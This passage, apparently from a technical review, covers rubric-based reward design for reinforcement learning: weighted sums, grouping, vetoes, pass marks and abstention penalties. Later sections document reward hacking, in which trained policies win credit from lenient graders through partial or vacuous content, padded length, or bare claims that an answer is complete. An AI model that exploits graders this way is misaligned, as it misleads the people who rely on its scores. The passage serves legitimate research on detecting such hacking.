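*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found this pattern in medical training. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO and explicit aggregation, using rubrics with about 30 criteria per question, then measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on each question's detailed checklist, the kind of target used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians wrote and that were not used in training. These criteria check whether the answer makes the right decision for the person asking, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly.

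Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The policy's answers became about four times as long. In response to the message "My baby has a fever", it wrote 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury an emergency referral in text. When the researchers repeated the runs and saved checkpoints, appropriateness had already fallen from 55.8 to 35.9 after 50 of 300 steps.

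A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, applied the physicians' criteria and agreed with individual physicians nearly as well as physicians agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65 on a measure where 1 is perfect). The size of the fall depends on the judge, and a model from the same family as the training grader measured it at 8 points instead of 28. The direction is more certain, because two judges from different families also compared whole answers without a rubric and preferred the untrained model in 66% and 94% of the medical pairs with a clear winner.

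Before training the model, the researchers tested its incentives by editing its answers to 300 medical cases and recording how the reward changed, in points out of 100. Naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, no more than a harmless paraphrase did. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test did not lower it at all. A policy could therefore drop its most important advice, name one more checklist item, and still get a higher reward. Any developer with a rubric and a grader can run this check, and it costs far less than a training run.

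### Changing only how criteria combine

The remedy in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* is to group criteria that must all hold. Before training, a language model sorts each checklist into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical consultation. It rewrites each group as a short description and adds a failure clause naming a fault that cancels the group's credit. The grader then returns one verdict per group, weighted by the sum of its criteria's weights.

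For a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, 32 criteria were combined into four groups: recognizing an emergency, explaining possible causes, describing the expected tests and communicating clearly. An answer fails the emergency group if it presents the situation as non-urgent, whatever else it contains.

To find out what made the difference, the researchers trained more policies with the same optimizer but different rewards. Each result in the table is an average over three runs.

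| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Original criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Original criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Rewritten groups, failure clauses removed | 34.5 | 34.9 |
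| Rewritten groups, four levels of credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| One rewritten group for the whole rubric | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 lost points of appropriateness, and implicit aggregation recovered 10.7. Both changes also raised coverage. Shorter answers did not help, which suggests that length was a result of the problem rather than its cause. New weights did not help either, even though that version also removed credit for formatting and duplicate criteria and penalized needless tests. A strong penalty for drifting from the original model brought appropriateness back to 49.3, but coverage then rose by less than 2 points because the policy had learned so little.

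Groups with four levels of credit did about as well as groups with all-or-nothing credit, and so did a single rating for the whole checklist, so strict all-or-nothing credit doesn't seem to be important. In all three versions, no criterion earns points by itself. The results also support Gunjal and colleagues' preference for implicit aggregation, which is much simpler to set up than rewritten groups.

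The comparison is slightly less clean than the researchers suggest, because grouping changed the grader's task as well as the arithmetic. The grader itself decided whether all the criteria in a group held. A stricter test would use code to combine the original separate verdicts into groups. Without that test, part of the improvement could come from the grader judging related criteria differently when it considers them together.

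Grouping also leaves much of the compensation in place, because the group scores are still added together. In the car accident example, the emergency group carries 59 of 233 points, so an answer that fails to send the patient for urgent care could still earn 75% of the total reward through the other three groups. The weights come from the checklist, so a stage with many minor criteria can count for more than a vital one with few. This may help explain why every reward in the table that raised coverage also left the policy less appropriate than the untrained model.

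Supervised training did better in medicine. A model that imitated example answers reached 66.3 on appropriateness, with about the same coverage as the rewritten groups. Each example was the answer with the highest rubric score out of six, so the rubric was useful for choosing among a few answers even though prolonged training against it did harm. But imitation lowered the larger Qwen3-8B's accuracy on GPQA Diamond by 12 points, while reinforcement learning with either the weighted sum or the rewritten groups raised it by about 7.

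The pattern was weaker outside medicine. On a common set of four criteria for appropriateness, training with the weighted sum lowered scores by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in writing, for reasons the researchers do not know. In dialogue, implicit aggregation worked about as well as rewriting the groups. In science, changing the aggregation alone recovered at most 3.2 points, while rewriting the groups recovered 7.5. The science rubrics were also much shorter, with 7.5 criteria on average, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the subject from that of the rubric's shape.

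### What grouping costs

A weighted sum pays the same amount for progress on a criterion whatever happens to the others. Within a group, the payment depends on the rest of the group. If the policy meets each criterion independently, a small increase in the probability of meeting criterion i raises the expected reward at the rate

( group weight / total weight ) × ( probability that all the other criteria in the group hold )

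Within a group, the policy therefore gains most from improving on the criterion it is least likely to meet, because that criterion most often keeps it from getting the credit. In the hospital example, once the policy reliably gives the routine advice, nearly all the remaining gain in that group comes from the referral.

Grouping criteria, so that an answer earns credit only if it meets all of them, makes the reward sparser. Suppose a group has eight criteria and the policy meets each one independently 60% of the time. Only 1.7% of answers then meet all eight, and there is an 87% chance that none of eight sampled answers earns the credit. If the policy meets each criterion 80% of the time, that chance falls to 23%. Grouping is therefore least informative early in training, when partial credit is most useful.

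The problem is most extreme in the version that treats the whole rubric as one group. In 63% to 66% of its samples, all eight answers received the same reward, which left GRPO no differences to learn from. This version matched the other rewritten groups on appropriateness but scored 1.5 points lower on coverage.

Grouping can also amplify a grader's mistakes. If a grader wrongly rejects 5% of the criteria that an answer meets, a weighted sum loses 5% of the deserved reward on average. If the code gives reward only when eight separate verdicts are all positive, a perfect answer fails 34% of the time. Mahdavi and colleagues saw a similar effect when they accepted a proof only if every step passed separately. Asking for one verdict on the whole group keeps these errors from compounding, but the grader may then overlook a criterion.

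The weighted sum has an advantage on tasks that reward breadth. On ResearchQA, which tests how fully an answer covers the scholarly literature, the weighted sum scored 62.9 with the 4-billion-parameter model and 65.8 with the larger one, compared with 61.1 and 64.9 for rewritten groups. The policies trained with rewritten groups summarized the main approaches but sometimes left out minor ones. Across seven benchmarks in four fields, however, rewritten groups scored 1.3 points higher than the weighted sum with the smaller model (95% interval, 0.2 to 2.4).

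### Deductions and vetoes

Rubrics can also list faults. Some training code subtracts points when an answer has a listed fault, while the reward in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds points when the answer avoids it. The choice makes no difference to standard GRPO, because it shifts and rescales every answer's total in the same way. It matters if the code raises negative totals to zero, because a bad answer and a worse one can then both score zero.

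Deducting points for mistakes may do little in practice. Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on HealthBench questions with and without pitfall criteria, and both scored 37.2%. They suspect that the model writing the rubric cannot easily predict which mistakes the policy will make. A policy trained with only the essential criteria scored 34.9%, and one trained without importance labels scored 38.8%. These figures have no margins of error, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

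A policy can make up for a deduction by earning points elsewhere, but it can't make up for a veto, which removes the reward altogether. Several recent systems use one:

- Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, give no reward to an answer that fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two.
- Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V-Rubrics*, withdraw credit for both the final answer and the positive criteria when an answer about an image falls into a listed pitfall.
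- Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, add criteria during training when the policy finds a loophole, and any answer that breaks one of these gets zero.

These systems change other things too. Yu and colleagues, for example, report gains of 0.8 to 1.7 points over training with final-answer checks, but their method also uses software to check some of the criteria.

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a veto more directly in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*. They studied criteria that apply only if another criterion is met. For example, an answer shouldn't earn credit for its use of evidence if its facts are wrong, or lose points for omitting a medical disclaimer if it gives no medical advice. (*MetaRubric* (2026) examines a related fault, in which an answer keeps credit after the required evidence is gone.) Lv and colleagues had a language model mark such dependencies in each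 rubric, then trained policies that differed only in how the code used them.

Their veto removes a criterion's effect completely when its prerequisite fails. Their alternative reduces the effect gradually. With one prerequisite, the adjusted score is

adjusted score = p × [ q + (1 − q) × λ ]

where p is the grader's score for the criterion, q is the score for the prerequisite, and λ is the share of credit that remains if the prerequisite certainly fails. They set λ to 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 for a condition that determines whether the criterion applies at all. If p is 1, q is 0.4 and the prerequisite is strong, the criterion keeps 52% of its credit. The veto would leave it with none.

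The table shows average scores on three benchmarks in medicine, writing and law, over three runs. For the last row, the researchers wrote each dependency into the criterion's wording and then used an ordinary weighted sum.

| Rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Veto | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Gradual reduction | 72.6 | 73.9 |
| Conditions written into the criteria | 69.9 | 70.4 |

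The veto did worse than ignoring the dependencies. Lv and colleagues attribute this to noisy grading, since one mistaken verdict on a prerequisite cancels credit that the answer deserves. In 300 human-labelled cases, the veto kept 23% of the legitimate credit, compared with 65% for gradual reduction. The benchmarks also use rubrics, so higher scores could partly reflect better coverage. However, human evaluators also preferred gradual reduction to the weighted sum in 73% of the blind comparisons that had a winner.

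This seems to contradict the benefit of grouping, which also withholds credit when one requirement fails. The difference probably comes from where the criteria are combined. Lv and colleagues' code applied the veto to separate verdicts, so a single error could spread to other criteria, whereas the grader in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* judged each group as a whole. No experiment has compared the two methods on the same rubrics.

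Writing the conditions into the criteria recovered a little over half of the gain from gradual reduction. A developer can do that by editing the rubric, without changing the training code.

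## How do rating scales and pass marks change what is learned?

A developer also has to choose how fine-grained the grader's verdicts can be. The grader can answer yes or no, pick from a few grades, or use a scale such as 0 to 10. The training code can then make the result coarser by applying a pass mark.

### What a pass mark discards

Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, treats a pass-or-fail verdict as a hidden score compared with a cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is 6 out of 10 and four answers have hidden scores of 2, 5, 7 and 9. If every score moves halfway towards 6, they become 4, 5.5, 6.5 and 7.5, and the same two answers pass. Cole calls any such change a stretch:

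new score = cutoff + d × (old score − cutoff)

where d is any positive number. No score crosses the cutoff, so no verdict changes. A third grade, for scores between 3 and 6, makes the change visible, because the weakest answer moves from the lowest grade to the middle one.

The same thing can happen to a whole policy. Suppose two policies have normally distributed scores, one with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, the other with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. With a pass mark of 6, both pass 16% of the time, because 6 is one standard deviation above each mean. But the first policy scores below 3 only 2% of the time, while the second does so 31% of the time. Adding a second cutoff at 3 distinguishes the two policies, because the shares of the three resulting grades determine both the mean and the standard deviation.

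Cole tested this on grades from real training runs of Qwen3-4B. A larger Qwen model graded its answers to problems from MATH and SciBench (college science) on seven criteria, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 for each. Cole fitted the model to early grades and then stretched one criterion at a time. All 14 stretches left the pass-or-fail verdicts unchanged, as the mathematics guarantees. With three grades and a stretch of 1.5, a statistical test on 1,024 answers would detect the change at least 96.5% of the time. That figure is optimistic because the test uses the exact score distributions, both of which a developer would have to estimate.

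The model did not fit HealthBench, where its predictions were worse than predicting no change. It assumes that ordinary improvement raises one shared quality, which lifts all the criteria together. Cole suggests that medical answers may instead improve on particular criteria. The model fit MATH and SciBench only approximately, and the cutoffs drifted during training, although the proof requires them to stay fixed.

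However fine the scale, grades can't separate a confident style from real improvement if both raise every criterion in the same proportions. Cole constructed two policies with identical grades and an 18-point difference in predicted accuracy, but four searches through real training outputs found no exact case of this kind.

These results concern what a developer can detect from the verdicts. Cole did not compare policies trained with two grades to policies trained with three. If the raw score on a single criterion were the reward, a stretch that applied equally to every answer to a question would not affect training, because GRPO would cancel it. It matters more that a pass mark discards the ranking among the answers that pass and among those that fail.

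A pass mark also changes how much a model gains from taking risks. Suppose one way of answering always scores 6, while another scores 3 or 9 with equal probability. Both average 6. If the pass mark is 5, the first does better because it always passes. If the pass mark is 7, the second does better because it passes half the time and the first never does.

### When almost nothing passes

A high pass mark can leave a policy with almost no reward to learn from. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-14B on questions about the heart, with six answers per question and a separate yes-or-no verdict on each criterion. After training, it calculated the rewards that several rules would have given to 6,000 of the training answers.

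Under a pass-or-fail rule that required a perfect answer, 21 of the 6,000 answers (0.35%) earned a reward. Answers that met about 90% of the weighted criteria got zero. The 21 rewarded answers can belong to at most 21 of the 1,000 groups, so at least 97.9% of the groups had only zero scores and would have provided no training signal under GRPO. Rules that gave credit in proportion to the criteria met rewarded 62.2% of answers.

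The other 38% got nothing even with partial credit. The grader's prompt may be partly responsible. It labels each criterion the "correct answer", and its instructions are to extract an exact final answer from the response and to mark "no" for any ambiguity or lack of equivalence. Those instructions suit a numerical problem better than a criterion about whether an answer recommends urgent care.

The comparison of reward rules rescored existing answers, and the researchers report no policy trained with the pass-or-fail rule. They did train policies with several graded rewards, and tested them on 500 heart-related HealthBench questions:

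| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 36.2% |
| Weighted sum (explicit aggregation) | 39.6% |
| One overall rating (implicit aggregation) | 41.2% |
| Hybrid | 49.8% |
| Complexity-aware | 50.2% |

The hybrid reward gives up to 15 points in proportion to the criteria met, subtracts points for faults and adds 5 for a perfect answer. The complexity-aware reward raises the score to the power 1.2 and multiplies the result by a bonus for questions with long rubrics. Ahmadi and colleagues argue that this bonus makes the policy learn more from difficult questions. But the bonus is the same for every answer to a question, so GRPO cancels it when dividing by the standard deviation. The hybrid reward does not have this bonus and did about as well.

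The reason for the 9- to 11-point advantage over the two older rules is therefore unclear. The two better policies also took about 10 seconds per answer, compared with 6 for the other two, which suggests that their answers were longer. The medical experiments in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* showed that longer answers can cover more of a rubric without giving better advice.

Avoiding zeros is also not enough. Another reward, called neural, was above zero for all 6,000 answers, but the policy trained with it did not differ significantly from the starting model.

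### True or false against 0 to 10

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, trained policies with two versions of a grader, one that marked each criterion true or false and one that rated each criterion from 0 to 10. Everything else stayed the same, including the weighted sum that turned the verdicts into a reward.

The researchers trained two small policies with each of two graders, on medical questions and on scientific ones. A stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then scored the policies on two tests per subject. The table shows how many points out of 100 each policy gained from training with ratings instead of true-or-false verdicts.

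| Grader | Policy | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | ResearchQA | RaR-Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | −0.1 | −1.1 | +2.9 | +3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-1.7B | −0.8 | +0.2 | −0.3 | −1.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | +0.6 | +0.5 | +1.9 | +1.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-1.7B | +0.8 | +0.5 | +3.2 | −0.2 |

Ratings won 10 of the 16 comparisons. By chance alone, they would win at least that many 23% of the time. They won 7 of 8 with the stronger grader, GPT-OSS-20B, and 3 of 8 with the weaker one. The result for the stronger grader is more convincing, but the average gain was only 1.1 points, and several gains were no larger than the variation between repeated runs. Each trained policy also supplies two of the comparisons, so the comparisons aren't independent. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, ratings won three of four tests, based on the best checkpoint for each.

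The gains may have been small partly because the reward was never truly pass-or-fail. A sum of ten equally weighted true-or-false verdicts can take 11 values. With true-or-false verdicts, only 3% to 8% of groups were uniform, meaning all their rewards were identical, whereas the heart study lost nearly all its signal. Ratings reduced tied pairs in all eight training settings and uniform groups in seven, but there were few uniform groups to remove.

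Zhang and colleagues suggest that fewer ties explain the better policies, but their other experiments only partly support this. When the weaker grader judged all the criteria in one call instead of separately, the share of uniform groups on scientific questions rose from 5% to 25% for one policy and from 3% to 34% for the other. Three of the four science scores then fell, by 1.1 to 3.9 points. But when the same grader gave its verdict before its explanation rather than after, ties also became more common in all four settings, and all eight test scores rose. They suggest that a weak grader's mistaken explanation can lead it to a wrong verdict. Better verdicts may therefore matter more than fewer ties.

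Ratings did not make the graders more accurate overall. GPT-OSS-20B agreed less with the consensus of three stronger models when it gave ratings, even though its ratings usually trained better policies. A grader can be less accurate on average and still rank answers to the same question in a way that is more useful for training.

The study also tested how much instructions about leniency change the scores in each format. A conservative prompt limited credit to what was directly observable in the answer, and a permissive one allowed credit for what the answer reasonably supported. Ratings changed less than true-or-false verdicts in seven of eight settings, partly because the measure counts a move from 6 to 7 as a change of 0.1 and a reversed verdict as a change of 1. The smaller changes still mean smaller changes in reward, but GRPO can magnify them when the rewards in a group are close together.

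### Two cases where finer grades did not help

Two other experiments compared graded and all-or-nothing rewards without using a language model as the grader. A fixed calculation determined the partial credit.

Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions using search and a calculator. One reward required the model's answer to match the known answer exactly, while the other gave partial credit for words the two answers shared. Average accuracy across five benchmarks was 48.0% with exact matching and 48.2% with partial credit.

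The average combines opposite effects. Partial credit raised accuracy on factual questions, for example from 21.1% to 22.9% on MuSiQue, which requires several searches per question, but lowered it on school arithmetic and questions about financial tables. A partial match in a name often means that the policy has found the right person, but a partial match in a number may not mean that the answer is nearly right. If the correct answer is "12.4 million dollars", for instance, "14.2 million dollars" earns two-thirds of the reward because it shares two of the three words.

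Kumar and colleagues also used a training method that compares each result with a prediction of the policy's success. With this method, a policy can learn from a question even when every attempt fails, so partial credit is less necessary than with GRPO.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *R3S*, rewarded a model for translating mathematical problems from English. The model tried to solve each translated problem six times, and a program checked the answers. An all-or-nothing reward gave 1 if any attempt succeeded. A graded reward gave full credit if the success rate was less than 0.2 below the rate on the original English problem, and half credit for any lower rate above zero. Average accuracy on mathematical problems in five languages was 47.4% with the all-or-nothing reward and 46.8% with the graded reward.

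Liu and colleagues suggest that six attempts are too few to measure a success rate accurately, and a calculation supports them. If the model solves a problem half the time and a perfect translation leaves that rate unchanged, chance alone would reduce the translation to half credit about 20% of the time. This figure allows for the researchers' rule that the model must first solve the problem in at least two of six English attempts. The simple reward would wrongly reject the same translation only 1.6% of the time. However, the final results differ by only 0.6 points, and the researchers give no margin of error for that difference.

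### When a finer scale adds signal

Whether an extra grade helps depends on how often answers would otherwise tie and whether the grader can rank the tied answers correctly. The frequency of ties is easy to estimate from the pass rate. If 0.35% of answers pass, as in the heart study, only about 2% of groups of six answers contain both a pass and a failure. That share rises to 47% at a pass rate of 10% and 97% at a pass rate of 50%, then falls again as the policy comes to pass nearly every time. A fixed pass mark can therefore be too high at the start of training and too low at the end.

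The second part depends on the size of the grader's errors. If the errors on two answers are independent and normally distributed, then

P(the better answer scores higher) = Φ( gap / ( √2 × error ) )

where Φ is the normal distribution function, gap is the true difference in quality and error is the standard deviation of the grader's errors. With an error of 1 point, the grader ranks two answers correctly 76% of the time if they differ by 1 point, but only 56% of the time if they differ by 0.2. A pass mark that fails both answers ignores that difference. A fine scale gives them different rewards, and 44% of the time the worse answer gets the higher one.

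With a pass mark, however, noise remains and is concentrated near the mark, where a tiny grading error can change the reward from 0 to 1. Fine scores limit the damage from such an error but allow more small errors elsewhere. This trade-off fits the results of Zhang and colleagues, in which ratings helped more consistently with the stronger grader.

Cole recommends at least three grades: "not met", "partially met" and "fully met". A middle grade can help only if the grader uses it. In Cole's runs, the grader chose it for about 17% of all ratings, but for only 7% of ratings on one criterion.

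### Credit for not answering

Pass-or-fail grading gives "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that this rewards guessing, because a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same argument and adds that model graders often accept fluent answers that are wrong.

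The proposed remedy is to give 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for an error, where t is a chosen level of confidence. If the policy's answer is correct with probability p, the expected reward for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 for t = 0.5, 3 for t = 0.75 and 9 for t = 0.9. (The paper gives 2 for t = 0.75, but a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds.) Ordinary pass-or-fail grading has no penalty, so its threshold is zero.

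*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes the rule for tests and recommends stating t in the instructions to make the penalty for an error explicit. A developer could also use the rule as a training reward. The table shows the advantages under GRPO for a hypothetical group of eight answers, with two correct answers, four errors and two abstentions.

| Penalty for an error | Correct | Error | Abstention |
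|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pass or fail) | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 1 (t = 0.5) | 1.51 | −0.90 | 0.30 |
| 3 (t = 0.75) | 1.26 | −0.98 | 0.70 |
| 9 (t = 0.9) | 1.10 | −1.00 | 0.89 |

Unless wrong answers are penalized, training discourages abstentions as strongly as errors. Adding a penalty encourages abstentions, which is appropriate here because only a third of the attempted answers were correct. But with the largest penalty, a correct answer earns little more than an abstention, so training does less to teach the policy to solve the problem.

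The penalty has no effect in a group without abstentions. If every answer is either correct or wrong, GRPO produces the same advantages whether the penalty is 0 or 9, because it rescales any two reward values in the same way. A policy that abstains 1% of the time produces an abstention in only about 8% of groups of eight. The developer may first have to teach it to abstain through example answers or instructions in the prompt.

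The grader's own errors also move the threshold. At t = 0.75, a lenient grader that accepts 20% of wrong answers lowers the threshold from 75% confidence to 69%, and one that accepts half of them lowers it to 50%. A strict grader that rejects 10% of correct answers raises it to 83%. If the grader rejects 25%, answering never raises the expected score, even when the policy is certain to be right. The same is true at any t once the grader rejects at least a fraction 1 − t of correct answers. With the strict proof prompt that Mahdavi and colleagues tested, GPT-OSS-120B rejected 55% of correct proofs, so even a penalty of 1 would make it best never to submit a proof.

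Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained policies with a related reward that has no separate score for abstaining. The policy gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and the reward combines correctness with a Brier score, which penalizes the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result:

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer costs 0.81 at 90% confidence but only 0.01 at 10%. The policy does best by stating its true probability of being right, p, which gives an expected reward of p². This is never negative, so the policy should still offer its best answer, however uncertain. A developer can decide later which answers are too uncertain to show, whereas a fixed penalty for errors builds one threshold into training.

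Damani and colleagues report that this reward improved both accuracy and the match between stated confidence and actual success. Ordinary right-or-wrong rewards often worsened that match and led to more incorrect answers on other kinds of question. But if a model grader decides what counts as correct, the policy learns to predict the grader's verdict. For example, if the grader accepts every correct answer and 20% of wrong ones, stating 60% confidence maximizes the expected reward for an answer that has a 50% chance of being right.

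## How do models learn to exploit what a grader credits?

A policy that learns to predict its grader's verdicts can also learn which features of an answer earn a high score, including features that sway the grader without improving the answer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes two ways for scores to rise without better answers. The grader can credit criteria that an answer does not meet, or the rubric can omit something important, so that even a grader that applies it accurately rewards worse answers.

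The experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. Three other models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded Qwen's answers against the same rubrics, but their verdicts weren't used in training. All five graders received the same prompt, so the instructions can't be the reason their verdicts differed.

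### Credit for unmet criteria

Every 25 training steps, the researchers listed the criteria for which the policy had just gained credit. They then calculated how much of that new credit, by weight, all three outside graders rejected.

| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

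An ordinary accuracy test would have given little warning of this, because only 10% of GPT-4o-mini's medical verdicts and 20% of its scientific verdicts on the untrained model's answers were false acceptances.

Part of the rise in false credit could occur without the policy learning to exploit the grader, because as it runs out of criteria that it can really meet, grading errors make up more of the new credit. But the policy's answers also got worse on HealthBench, which a different model graded. The untrained model scored 21.4%. Training with the weaker grader, GPT-4o-mini, raised the score to 29.3% by step 200, but it fell to 27.7% by step 450, a loss of about a fifth of the gain (the paper says a quarter). The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 31.6%. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed much the same rise in false credit.

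A language model sorted 53,447 cases of false credit by cause. In 36% of them, the answer met only part of a criterion. In 35%, the grader inferred something the answer did not state, and in 29% it gave credit for a related claim or for merely being on topic. These proportions were nearly the same for both training graders, although GPT-4o-mini produced about seven times as many cases.

The grading prompt said that a criterion with several parts counts only if the answer meets all of them, but this instruction did not stop the grader from crediting partly met criteria. Splitting such criteria into single requirements might work better, but the experiment did not test that.

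The researchers also found a warning sign that needs no outside grader. They let the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how probable it found the same answers without the rubric:

gap = average per token of [ log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | question, rubric) ]

The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write if shown it. Within each run, the gap correlated at 0.91 to 0.97 with the outside graders' scores and peaked within 100 steps of when those scores did. The training grader's score kept rising until about the end of the run, so it gave no indication that training should stop earlier.

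When shown the rubric, the untrained model earned 75% of the medical credit from the outside graders. Without the rubric, it never earned more than 38% at any point in training with GPT-4o-mini. Apparently, the model could write most of the required content from the start but lacked information about what the rubric required.

### What the rubric leaves out

GPT-OSS-120B reduced false credit, but the medical policy trained with it as the grader still got worse in other ways. The three outside graders preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

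A likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded content for being present, and only 9% concerned errors or unwanted material. During training, answers nearly tripled in length. The policy's success rate rose from 27.6% to 42.5% on criteria that rewarded the presence of content, but fell from 51.6% to 49.6% on criteria about errors or unwanted material.

The comparison without a rubric still gave the grader a standard. Its prompt named five qualities, including conciseness, and instructed the grader to pay special attention to facts and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. These instructions built in some preference for the untrained model's shorter answers. On HealthBench, where physicians wrote the rubrics and faults carry more of the weight, the same kind of comparison favoured the untrained model in only 57% of pairs with a clear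 winner. The researchers also trained only one policy per setting.

### Vacuous Credit

Graders sometimes give false credit to answers that contain nothing a criterion asks for, which *MetaRubric* calls Vacuous Credit. In its example, a patient asks how often to attend checkups after getting a stent and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. The policy only says that guidelines differ between regions, but the grader marks the criterion as met. Empty assurances and generic safety advice can also earn points this way.

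The researchers tested how much credit depends on content, using 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training. GPT-5.5 made two versions of each answer, deleting everything the criterion required from one and only generic statements from the other. The table shows how often the edited answers still received credit.

| Grader | Required content deleted | Generic statements deleted |
|---|---|---|
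| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

A grader that checked for the content would score close to zero in the first column. Some of the original answers may never have contained the content, so the edit had nothing to remove, but in those cases the original credit was already false. The test depends on GPT-5.5 having deleted everything relevant.

Under GRPO, giving one answer credit it didn't earn also changes the training signal for the other answers in the group. Suppose asking for the patient's location is worth 0.4 of the reward. Answers A, B and C ask for it, and answer D does not but receives the credit anyway.

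| Answer | Deserved reward | Deserved advantage | Reward given | Resulting advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 1.39 | 0.8 | 1.34 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.6 | −0.45 |
| C | 0.5 | −0.28 | 0.5 | −1.34 |
| D | 0.3 | −1.39 | 0.7 | 0.45 |

Training now encourages the answer that skipped the question and discourages B, which asked it. If a grader instead gave every answer this credit, the policy would have no incentive to ask.

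### Claims in place of content

In *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), the policy learned to declare that its answer was complete and correct instead of giving the derivation or explanation that the question called for.

One study compared two ways of preparing a policy for reinforcement learning. In one, the policy imitated complete answers from a larger model that had seen the rubric and been told to maximize the rubric score. In the other, the policy wrote its own text and learned to match the larger model's probabilities for each next token. Both policies then trained on rubric scores from Qwen3-32B.

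After 600 training steps on scientific questions, the researchers searched the answers for claims of correctness or references to the rubric. Qwen3-32B regraded the flagged answers with a new prompt that told it to give no credit for such claims alone and to quote supporting text for every content criterion it accepted. The researchers then removed credit if the quotation was missing, was only a heading, or merely asked for an answer.

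| Preparation | Answers flagged | Original score | After regrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating complete answers | 75.2% | 0.830 | 0.404 |
| Matching token probabilities | 1.7% | 0.894 | 0.889 |

The first policy lost about half its score. Nearly all of the drop came from the grader's new verdicts, since the check on quotations lowered the score only from 0.422 to 0.404. So the same grader could often distinguish a claim from the content itself once the prompt required it to. The prompt added the warning and the quotations together, so the test doesn't show how much each contributed.

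The second policy's tiny drop is weak evidence that the grader judges honest answers fairly under the new prompt. The grader reread only 1.7% of that policy's answers, so even rejecting them all would have lowered the policy's score by less than 0.02. On held-out scientific questions, GPT-4o-mini graded every answer with a similar prompt, and the two methods' scores were much closer, at 0.682 and 0.735 for a 3-billion-parameter policy and 0.815 and 0.829 for a 7-billion-parameter one. Those scores may come from different points in training.

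The larger model's instructions seem to have shaped the exploit. In another run, Wang and colleagues asked it to write a complete answer, without mentioning maximizing the score. The policy that imitated these answers later began submitting outlines of what an answer should discuss. By step 896, a simple rule flagged 42.6% of its answers as outlines, and regrading cut the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

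Graders that reason before giving a score can also be misled, as Liu, Yu and colleagues found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026).

### An exploit that did not return

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Jinyan Su, 2026) describes an exploit that appeared by accident in one of 16 training runs. The runs paired each of four models with each of four mixtures of training data. Twelve of them included factual questions from HotpotQA, a dataset with known answers. GPT-4o graded the models' answers to these questions using the template from SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers. The template is long, with worked examples and rules about typos, hedging and numerical tolerance.

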